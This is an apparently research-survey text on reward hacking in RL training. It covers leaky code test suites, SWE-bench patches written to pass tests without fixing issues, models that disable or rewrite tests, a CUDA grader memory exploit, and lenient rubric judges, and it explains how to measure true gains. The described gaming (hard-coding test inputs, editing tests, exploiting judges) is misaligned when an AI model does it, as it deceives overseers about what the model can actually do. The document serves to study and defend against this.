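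### How many of the rewarded programs were really wrong?

The extra tests also have faults, so a program that fails one is not necessarily wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 1,342 of them, or 47.57%, were wrong. In most of the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used an input the problem did not allow, or required a convention the problem had left open, or else the program ran out of time or memory.

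The 47.57% figure is uncertain (95% interval: 36% to 61%) because the cases cluster in a small number of problems. It also depends on the rules for deciding when the program is at fault. Zhang's first rules gave 69%, and the figure fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests.

The confirmed wrong programs make up about 4.2% of everything the models wrote in those runs, so they can account for roughly 4 of the 8.4 points of extra reward. Much of the rest probably comes from a reference grader that was too strict.

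Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models. The truly wrong share was 45.37% for deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and 62.78% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although Zhang audited the Llama programs less thoroughly. All three models earned substantial reward for programs with real bugs.

### Existing errors or learned exploits?

Zhang argues that the models were already making the mistakes that the original tests let through, and did not learn to exploit those tests. Zhang calls this selection.

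Much of the evidence comes from the models before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from each model and ran both suites on them. For Qwen, 77 training problems had at least one program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the accepted programs on those problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Problems with a higher share of false positives before training also tended to have a higher share during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

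The trained and untrained models also made much the same mistakes. Zhang picked 11 problems with persistent false positives and sampled new programs from the untrained models. On nine of the 11, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong programs as among the trained models' (the count ranges from seven to ten depending on the method). On the problem that produced the most confirmed wrong programs, all 55 were different, whereas a policy that had discovered a reliable trick would probably repeat it.

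GRPO did give the models a chance to learn from the flaw. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same reward, so the update does not favour either. But in 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the update reinforced only code that failed the extra tests. The proportion of such groups did not grow, however.

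Zhang detected no increase in the share of false positives among rewarded programs when training ran longer. The DeepSeek and Llama models each had three further runs of 800 steps with each test suite. The result is fairly good evidence for DeepSeek but weaker for Llama, because the Llama test would have missed a rise of about four points nearly two times out of three.

A likely reason is that each problem's tests had different gaps. The bug in the largest-number function earns no reward on a problem about sorting names. In the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen, training likewise reduced errors that worked on only one problem. However, Zhang's results come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters writing very short programs, and larger models are better able to find general tricks.

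There was also weak evidence of harm on some held-out problems. On the 47 held-out MBPP problems whose original tests had a known gap, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests were 1.60 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. But five problems accounted for most of that difference, and the DeepSeek models showed the reverse, so the difference may be due to chance.

Zhang recommends judging progress on problems the model has not trained on. That is sensible, but the new problems also need better tests, because the original tests for those 47 had gaps too.

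### Real software tasks that accept wrong fixes

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. The model writes a patch for each issue, and a test suite checks whether the issue is fixed. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often these suites would accept a wrong patch.

Rajan asked two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue, using a sample of 49 tasks. For each patch that passed, a script ran the patched code and the gold patch on 6 to 12 further inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch on any of those inputs.

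| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference affects a case described in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The Sonnet 5.5 figures, averaged over three runs, show that a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The 57.8% figure is a poor guide to training, because a policy would not normally see the gold patch. The last column is the safest measure of wrong behaviour, since a patch that differs from the gold patch elsewhere may be a valid alternative. All 49 tasks come from just two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

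These figures are from the November 2026 version of the paper. Some papers, including *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, quote rates from an earlier version, which counted 14 of the same tasks (28.6%) as hackable with Sonnet 4. Rajan later found that every passing patch on three of those 14 was the correct fix, which lowered the rate to 22.4%.

Other benchmarks have similar gaps. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks in which an agent works at a computer's command line. Leading models could hack 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. Rajan found hacks for 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, even though its maintainers had spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks. Hacks were found for only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1.

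### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack shows what a test suite would accept if a model tried to fool it. To see what suites have accepted in practice, Rajan examined 5,016 trajectories (full records of an agent's work on a task) from the SWE-smith project. The project's developers kept only trajectories whose patch passed the tests and used them to fine-tune a model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. This training is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the tests similarly determine which behaviour the model learns.

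Rajan compared 873 of the patches with the gold patch, and 169 of them (19.4%) behaved differently from it on a case that the issue describes. No person labelled these cases. A language model reviewed them and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the patches compared. A second model agreed on 56 of those and judged 32 others wrong, so the estimate ranges from 6.4%, counting only the fixes both models judged wrong, to 10.5%, counting those either did.

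The rate is close to the one in Zhang's Qwen runs, where about 7% of rewarded programs were actually wrong, although the tasks and methods are very different. Rajan's estimates for two other training sets are lower, at 5.4% and 2.3%.

Some of the wrong fixes were genuine but incomplete attempts, such as one that loaded 400 of the 589 items it should have. Others checked for the inputs used by the tests and returned hard-coded answers. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate both kinds. Rajan did not measure how this affected SWE-agent-LM-32B.

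Adding tests makes a suite stricter but not necessarily more accurate, because the new tests can contain errors. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the gold patch, so a developer who added them without checking would have rejected the correct fix. The faults that Zhang found in MBPP+ show the same problem.

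### Do weak tests raise published scores?

If models benefit from weak tests, they should do unusually well on hackable tasks. Rajan tested this on 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. Their solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. (The match with the old 28.6% hackability rate is a coincidence.) Of the 134 submissions, 130 did better on the hacked tasks.

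Task difficulty seriously confounds this comparison. To hack a task, the attacker must write a patch that passes its tests, and some tasks are much harder to pass than others, with or without cheating. Sonnet 5.5 passed 32 of the 49 tasks in that run, including all 28 hackable ones. Comparing those 32 tasks with the other 17 gives almost the same advantage, 27.1 points.

To separate the two effects, Rajan compared the hackable tasks with random selections containing the same number of passable tasks. The random selections showed an equally large advantage 9% of the time, so the result could easily be chance. When Rajan combined three attacker runs, that figure fell to 1.4%. Weak tests may therefore raise published scores somewhat, but only a few passable tasks resisted hacking, so the comparison rests on little data.

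The size of any such effect is also unclear. A patch can be correct even if the task's test suite is weak, and a separate review of 1,344 passing patches on another benchmark, DeepSWE, confirmed only 12 as wrong.

### When the model can edit the tests

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code so that an exact reference grader could run alongside the training grader. Each problem is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must reach a target using each given number once. For example, it can make 7 from 3, 5 and 8 with 3 × 5 − 8.

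The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can rewrite both. The training grader runs the files as the model leaves them, and its result is the proxy reward. The reference grader checks the model's expression against the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues call this second result the true reward and never use it in training. They count a response as reward hacking if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one.

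They first trained eight instruction-tuned models with GRPO. Six got better at the puzzles and did not exploit their access. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to pass without solving the puzzles.

The result changed when Khalifa and colleagues added a common preparatory step, fine-tuning the resistant models on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that earned the proxy reward, so the filter for the fine-tuning data had the same flaw as the grader for reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept were cheats.

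With that preparation, several of the previously resistant models learned to cheat within 100 steps of GRPO. In the final evaluation, 96.3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses passed the test without solving the puzzle, so its true accuracy was below 4%. But Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated after the same preparation, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Khalifa and colleagues also removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data and repeated the GRPO training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, which supports the idea that those examples were responsible for the collapse. Marking the data once with a reference grader, before training, was enough to prevent the collapse in this case.

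The examples also affected how models cheated. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always disabled the test, while the 3-billion-parameter model, which had seen no examples, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same environment, with demonstrations of which 10% are cheats. There too, a model trained on the proxy reward quickly stopped doing the arithmetic and learned to modify the test instead.

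These exploits could spread because the same edit works on every puzzle, including new ones. By contrast, Zhang's models could not edit the tests, and each bug that the tests missed was useful on only one or a few problems. This may explain why exploitation grew in the first experiment but not in Zhang's, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

The cheating also carried over to other tasks. After training on Countdown-Code, the 7-billion-parameter model was tested on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, with some of the tests visible. Of its programs that passed the visible tests, 38% cheated, up from 3% before any of this training. The trained models tended to copy expected answers into their programs. Another language model identified the cheats, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to good.

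Countdown-Code was designed to make cheating possible, so its cheating rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary training. Many developers hide the tests or prevent the model from changing them, which would rule out these exploits. But Khalifa and colleagues cite reports of test tampering in the training environments of large AI companies, which suggests that models can sometimes change the tests in practice.

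### A correction to published GPU speedups

In February 2025, Sakana AI had to correct a claim because a flawed grader had inflated it. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a system that translates operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into faster code for Nvidia's graphics processors. The grader checked that the new code gave the same output as the PyTorch version, then compared their running times.

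Lange and colleagues reported a median speedup of 1.34 times across the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a benchmark for this kind of code, but speedups of up to 381 times for individual operations.

Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company admitted within days that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the exploit let programs avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI apologised and promised to revise the paper.

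The revision appeared in September 2025 as Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an updated system on 200 KernelBench tasks and averaged a speedup of 3.13 times. After they excluded the tasks they considered compromised (88 of the 200 in their lists), the average fell to 1.49. The drop shows how much of an apparently large speedup can depend on flawed tasks, but the lower figure is not a direct correction of the February median, because the system, the tasks and the type of average all differ.

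Some of the excluded tasks involved correct programs. One 51-fold speedup came from a comparison with a needlessly slow PyTorch version. A 124-fold speedup came from a task whose answer was always the same constant, so the program could skip most of the work. In cases like these, the output can be correct even though the speedup is almost no evidence of skill at writing fast code.

Sakana AI's system used search and did not train a model. Existing language models proposed programs, the grader tested and timed them, and the system put the fastest correct ones into later prompts as examples. The system used the same grader to select programs and to measure the reported speedups. Repeated selection alone was enough to favour programs that benefited from the grader's flaws.

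Reinforcement learning on KernelBench has had similar problems. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained on 180 of its tasks, reports that reward hacking was prevalent. Some responses copied the reference code instead of writing a faster version. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes other common kinds, such as writing new code that the program never uses, or doing nothing so that the grader reads an old result from memory. Kevin's developers studied these failures and added strict rule-based checks to the training grader.

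## What happens when the grader is a language model applying a rubric?

A judge model applying a rubric marks each criterion as met or unmet. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria marked as met divided by the total weight. Using a different judge with the same rubric can reveal criteria that the training judge misapplied, but not problems that the rubric doesn't cover.

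### From criteria to a reward

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a real rubric of 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the elbow. The table shows shortened versions of four criteria, along with weights and verdicts, both invented, for a model's responses at two points in training.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 200 | Training judge, step 225 | Panel of three other judges, step 225 |
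|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 10 | Yes | Yes | All accept |
| Says the peak is between ages 2 and 3 | 5 | No | Yes | All accept |
| Says it is much less common after age 5 and very rare after age 7 | 3 | No | Yes | All reject |
| Links the risk to loose ligaments and bone development | 2 | No | Yes | Two reject, one accepts |

The reward rises from 10/20, or 0.5, to 1.0. But if the later response never mentions age 7, the training judge has given it full credit for meeting only half of the third criterion, and GRPO will reinforce it as if it had met the whole criterion. Some rubrics also include negative weights for undesirable content, and a response earns credit by avoiding that content.

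### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested how much the choice of training judge matters. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, and kept everything else the same.

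A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three different companies, then re-graded the responses with the same rubrics. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. When GPT-4o-mini disagreed, it was usually more generous than the panel.

To separate learned exploitation from mistakes the judge was already making, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria, which the training judge accepts at one checkpoint but rejected 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. In the example, the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and all three members reject one with a weight of 3, so the rate is 30%. The criterion that split the panel doesn't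 count as exploited.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected about two-thirds of what the model had just learned to get the training judge to accept. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising.

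Harder criteria are unlikely to be the main reason the exploitation rate rose. A model meets the easy criteria first, so later credit is more likely to be a mistake even without exploitation, but the runs with GPT-OSS-120B used the same prompts and rubrics and showed no such rise. Using a larger policy didn't reduce the rise, which was about 25 points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters when GPT-4o-mini was the medical judge.

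The mistakes were less obvious than those of the maths judge, which accepted meaningless answers. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion, as in the example about age 7. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response only implied. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same.

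### Checking the result on other questions

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on 1,000 examples from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The untrained model scored 21.4%. Training with GPT-4o-mini raised the score to 29.3% at step 200, but about a fifth of that gain was gone by step 450, when the score was 27.7%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

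This supports the panel's finding that the run with the weaker judge went on too long, but it also shows that most of that run's improvement remained. The check is only partly independent because, although the questions and rubrics were new, the grader was still a language model, GPT-4.1, applying a rubric.

Yang and colleagues, also mostly at Scale AI, found a larger divergence. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it every 20 steps on a hard subset of HealthBench, with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as graders. GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. A constant difference in strictness can't explain the decline, because Claude's score would then have kept rising with GPT-4o-mini's. However, the comparison alone can't rule out that Claude's errors changed as the responses did.

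Yang and colleagues suspect that the model exploits generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur in many rubrics. A response template that satisfies one of these can earn reward on many prompts. To make such templates less reliable, they left out a random half of each rubric's criteria at every training step. In science, this raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. It raised the training judge's score on the full training rubrics by only 0.9 points, from 94.8% to 95.7%. Each figure comes from a single run.

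### When the training judge also gives the published score

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with different judges, including GPT-4o-mini, and then used GPT-4o-mini to score all the copies on HealthBench. Because of this overlap, they re-graded the saved responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, which is from a different model family.

| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
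|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89% | 30.80% | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54% | 28.47% | −5.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81% | 33.15% | −0.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.95% | 29.00% | −1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64% | 28.45% | −1.19 |

GPT-4o-mini scored the first three models almost equally, but GLM put the one trained with DeepSeek more than 2 points ahead. A stricter judge would lower all the scores, but the two models trained with OpenAI judges lost the most under GLM, especially the one trained with GPT-4o. Evaluating with a different OpenAI model therefore did not remove the apparent advantage. Liu and colleagues don't report a GLM score for the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of each gain was false. Their own method, which combines two training judges, came first under both graders.

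Further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model suggest that GPT-4o-mini is unusually lenient. One question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not. The response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The two judges disagreed strongly on about a quarter of 25,600 training responses, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases.

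### Knowing when to stop without a panel

Running three large judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a warning sign, the self-internalization gap, that needs no outside grader. They had the model write ten responses to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. They then measured how likely the model was to write those same responses with and without the rubric.

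The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric, minus the average with it. If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the model's ordinary responses become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

Those responses are a useful target because the panel scored them highly throughout training. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83, while the model's ordinary responses never exceeded 0.38.

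Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

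A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't measure how much of a gain is false. It also can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because measuring the gap means taking the rubric as the definition of a good response.

### The same rubric is a shared flaw

By all these measures, the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B went well. The training judge and the panel agreed closely, the gap kept narrowing, and the HealthBench score held up. Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the final model with the original on 500 prompts. The same three panel models judged the responses with and without the rubric. Without the rubric, they rated each response on five qualities and gave an overall score.

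Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 373 of them when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 355 when they didn't. The average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
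| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is probably because the rubrics mostly list things to include. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Only 8.6% went to accuracy checks and things to avoid. In the nursemaid's elbow example, a response could meet all four criteria and earn full reward while giving false advice about treatment.

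After training, the model met more of the criteria that reward content, but slightly fewer of those that require accuracy or restraint. Its responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more claims, including more false ones, although the share of false claims hardly changed. The model may have made more errors because it wrote more. These are correlations, and nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric to test that explanation.

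The judges without the rubric were still instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response, which probably helped the original model. A doctor who wanted every possibility listed might reasonably prefer the trained model. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that training made the responses worse overall, but it does show that a rubric score isn't enough to determine whether they got worse.

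A new judge that uses the old rubric is therefore still partly a shared grader. Its errors may differ from the original grader's, but both ignore whatever the rubric omits. A new rubric may not fully solve this if it has the same bias towards content. On HealthBench, where 76.1% of the weight rewards the presence of something, the disagreement between judges with and without the rubric was smaller but in the same direction. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts with clear winners, while judges without it preferred the original on 57%.

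A better training judge reduced the loss of quality. In ratings without a rubric, overall quality in the medical run fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31.

### How far to trust the panel

The panel's verdicts are useful as a reference only if they are closer to the truth than the training judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100.

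| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel's unanimous rejections | 80.5 | 80.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so when it disagrees with the panel, there is little reason to assume the panel is right. The exploitation rates of 15–28% under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore include many panel mistakes. The results for GPT-4o-mini are more convincing, because it agreed less with the experts and the exploitation rate under it rose during training.

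Requiring all three panel members to agree barely improved the match with the experts. This suggests that the members often make the same mistakes, which fits Gupta and Joshi's evidence of correlated errors among judge models. But experts also disagree with one another, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that the panel's agreement with the experts is within the usual range for human graders.

They describe the exploitation rate as a lower bound, since one lenient panel member is enough to hide an exploit. It is a lower bound only if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct. The expert test can't confirm this for the trained models, because it used responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been optimised against these judges or rubrics.

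### Planting biases in a rubric judge

Researchers can avoid relying on a panel by giving the judge a known flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. They recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could measure how much of the reward came from the planted bias.

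The experiments covered four biases on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a set of instruction-following tasks). Exploitation counted as having started once both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had passed set thresholds.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Start of exploitation, VerInstruct | Start of exploitation, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | Step 116 | Step 91 |
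| A warm closing remark | Not seen | Step 68 |
| A fixed response format | Step 301 | Not seen |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy was quicker to exploit features that already tended to appear in good responses. Early in training on HealthBench, warm closing remarks were about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was more common in unsuccessful ones. A larger bonus also sped up exploitation. For the planted phrases on HealthBench, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. The exact starting steps depend on the thresholds, especially for the format bias, which could plausibly have started anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

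Exploits that took longer to appear were no less harmful. The HealthBench model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1% on that benchmark, compared with 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without a planted bias. The model that learned to add warm closing remarks scored 43.2%, so it lost most of the benefit of training but did not fall below its starting score.

The experiment shows that a policy can find and exploit a bias in a rubric judge, but the timing of the exploitation is a poor guide to ordinary training. The planted bonus was large and almost always awarded, while a real judge's biases may be weaker or less consistent. The rubric score that Wang and colleagues used as a reference also came from a language model, so the policy could have been exploiting that model's biases too. Two of the researchers checked that score by hand at 24 points in training and found an average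 difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

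## How can a real gain be told apart from an exploited grader?

A small team can find out by saving the model's responses from before and after training and grading them again. A second grader gives a quick indication of whether the gain is real, and people who check a sample of the responses can estimate its size. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose held-out problems and have the model answer them before and after training, with the same prompt, sampling settings and length limit. Save every response in full, with the training grader's verdict.
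2. Mark both sets of responses with a second grader and compare the two measured gains.
3. Draw random samples of passes and failures from both sets. Have people judge them without knowing the grader's verdict or which version of the model wrote the response.
4. Estimate true accuracy before and after training, with a margin of error for the difference.

In the invented example, the training grader measured a gain of 14.6 points and a second grader without the flaw measured 1.8. A gap that wide shows that the training grader is responding to something other than ability, but it doesn't show what that is. The model may have learned to get wrong answers accepted, or just to write correct answers in a format that the training grader can read. If the two graders had agreed, the gain could have been real, or the graders could have shared a flaw. For rubric graders, the exploitation rate is a more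 specific signal, but it still depends on other judge models. People can tell these cases apart by labeling the answers.

### Estimating true accuracy from 200 labels

After training, the grader passes 606 of 1,000 responses. Suppose people check 100 random passes and find that 16 are wrong, then check 100 random failures and find that 3 are right. About 84% of the passes and 3% of the failures are therefore correct, and the estimated true accuracy is:

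0.606 × 0.84 + 0.394 × 0.03 ≈ 0.52

Of the 200 labelled responses, 87 (43.5%) are correct, but that percentage would be a poor estimate without weighting because the sample over-represents failures.

The 95% margin of error from checking only a sample is:

1.96 × √(0.606² × 0.84 × 0.16 / 100 + 0.394² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 100) ≈ 0.045

True accuracy on these responses is therefore about 52%, give or take 4.5 points, and the reported 60.6% is well outside that range. If the team had chosen 200 responses to label at random, ignoring the grader's verdicts, the margin would have been about 6.9 points.

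Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the passes, so labelling about 155 passes and 45 failures would cut the margin to 4 points for the same amount of work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar approach for judge models, using a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

### Why a 2-point gain needs thousands of labels

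The team also has to label responses from before training, when the grader passed 460 of 1,000. Suppose 2 of 100 sampled passes are wrong and 9 of 100 sampled failures are right.

| Share of all responses | Before training | After training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the training grader | 46.0% | 60.6% | +14.6 |
| Wrong but accepted | 0.9% | 9.7% | +8.8 |
| Correct but rejected | 4.9% | 1.2% | −3.7 |
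| Estimated true accuracy | 49.9% | 52.1% | about +2 |

According to the labels, 8.8 points of the measured gain come from wrong answers that the grader now accepts, and 3.7 come from correct answers that it no longer rejects. Only the remaining 2 points or so are a true gain.

Both accuracy estimates are uncertain, so the gain has a margin of error of about 5.6 points. The true change could be anything from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of nearly 8. The estimates are precise enough to reject a gain of 14.6 points, but not to distinguish a gain of 2 points from no gain.

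The evidence that the grader has become less reliable is much stronger. The share of wrong answers among the passes rose from 2% to 16%, a 14-point rise with a margin of error of about 8 points. Someone should read the 16 wrong answers that passed. If most of them share a phrase or a trick, the model has probably learned an exploit.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it from 5.6 points to 2 takes about eight times as many labels. The team would need nearly 800 labels from each of the four groups, or more than 3,000 in all, but none of the groups in the example is that large.

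Labelling all 2,000 responses wouldn't be enough either, because a different set of problems would give a somewhat different score. If the responses are independent, the margin of error on the gain would still be about 4.4 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,800 responses from each version of the model, and a study of that size would still miss a real 2-point gain about half the time. Using the same problems before and after training helps, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. Sampling eight responses to each problem helps less than using eight times as many problems.

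### Labels from before training do not carry over

Labelling only the responses from before training saves work, but it can leave most of the false gain in place because it assumes that the grader's reliability has not changed. In the example, a team that did this would treat 98% of the later passes and 9% of the later failures as correct, and would estimate that 63% of the later responses were correct.

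Lee and colleagues use a different correction, which rearranges the score identity:

p = (m − a) / (1 − a − b)

It remains valid when the model's accuracy changes, as long as the error rates a and b stay the same. Exploitation breaks that condition, which is why the old error rates gave an accuracy estimate of 67% in the invented example.

A grader's error rates can also differ between models that have never trained against it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a judge model to compare two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval (3.0 to 15.6 points behind) excluded the true difference. A method that used separate labels for each model put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with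 an interval that included the true difference.

A preliminary check would not have prevented this mistake. Fiedler found no statistically clear difference in the judge's J between the two models, but when two models are nearly tied, even a small difference in error rates can reverse their ranking.

A grader can also become less reliable as the responses get better. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without an answer key that rejected 68% of one model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring the grader's error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

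Before training, a team can cheaply look for flaws in its grader by trying meaning-preserving rewrites, running a static audit of its test suites, or instructing a language model to cheat. The last method cost Rajan about $10 for three runs on 49 coding tasks. These checks find weaknesses, but they can't show which ones the policy will learn to exploit.

For example, *ARE* (2025), a Meta paper on training and testing agents that use phone apps, tested its grader by altering correct sequences of actions and checking whether the verdict changed appropriately, but it warns that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". During reinforcement learning, an agent beat an early version of the grader by filling its messages with increasingly complex code, which led the judge model to accept meaningless answers. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a general check on message style. The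 grader described in the paper agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 agent runs, but those runs came from various models on a benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how well the grader would judge a policy trained to beat it.

### Where two graders disagree

The second grader can help the checkers find wrong passes quickly. The table divides the 1,000 post-training responses by the two graders' verdicts. It covers two cases, one where the second grader lacks the flaw that the model exploited and one where it has most of the same flaw. The numbers are again invented.

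| Verdicts | No shared flaw: responses | Of these, correct | Shared flaw: responses | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 466 | 460 | 546 | 460 |
| Only the training grader accepts | 140 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Only the second grader accepts | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Both reject | 382 | 2 | 382 | 2 |

If the graders share no flaw, they disagree on 152 responses, including 90 of the 96 wrong passes. A random sample of 152 passes would contain about 24 wrong passes. If the team labelled the disagreements and trusted the graders whenever they agreed, it would estimate an accuracy of 52.4%, close to the true 52%.

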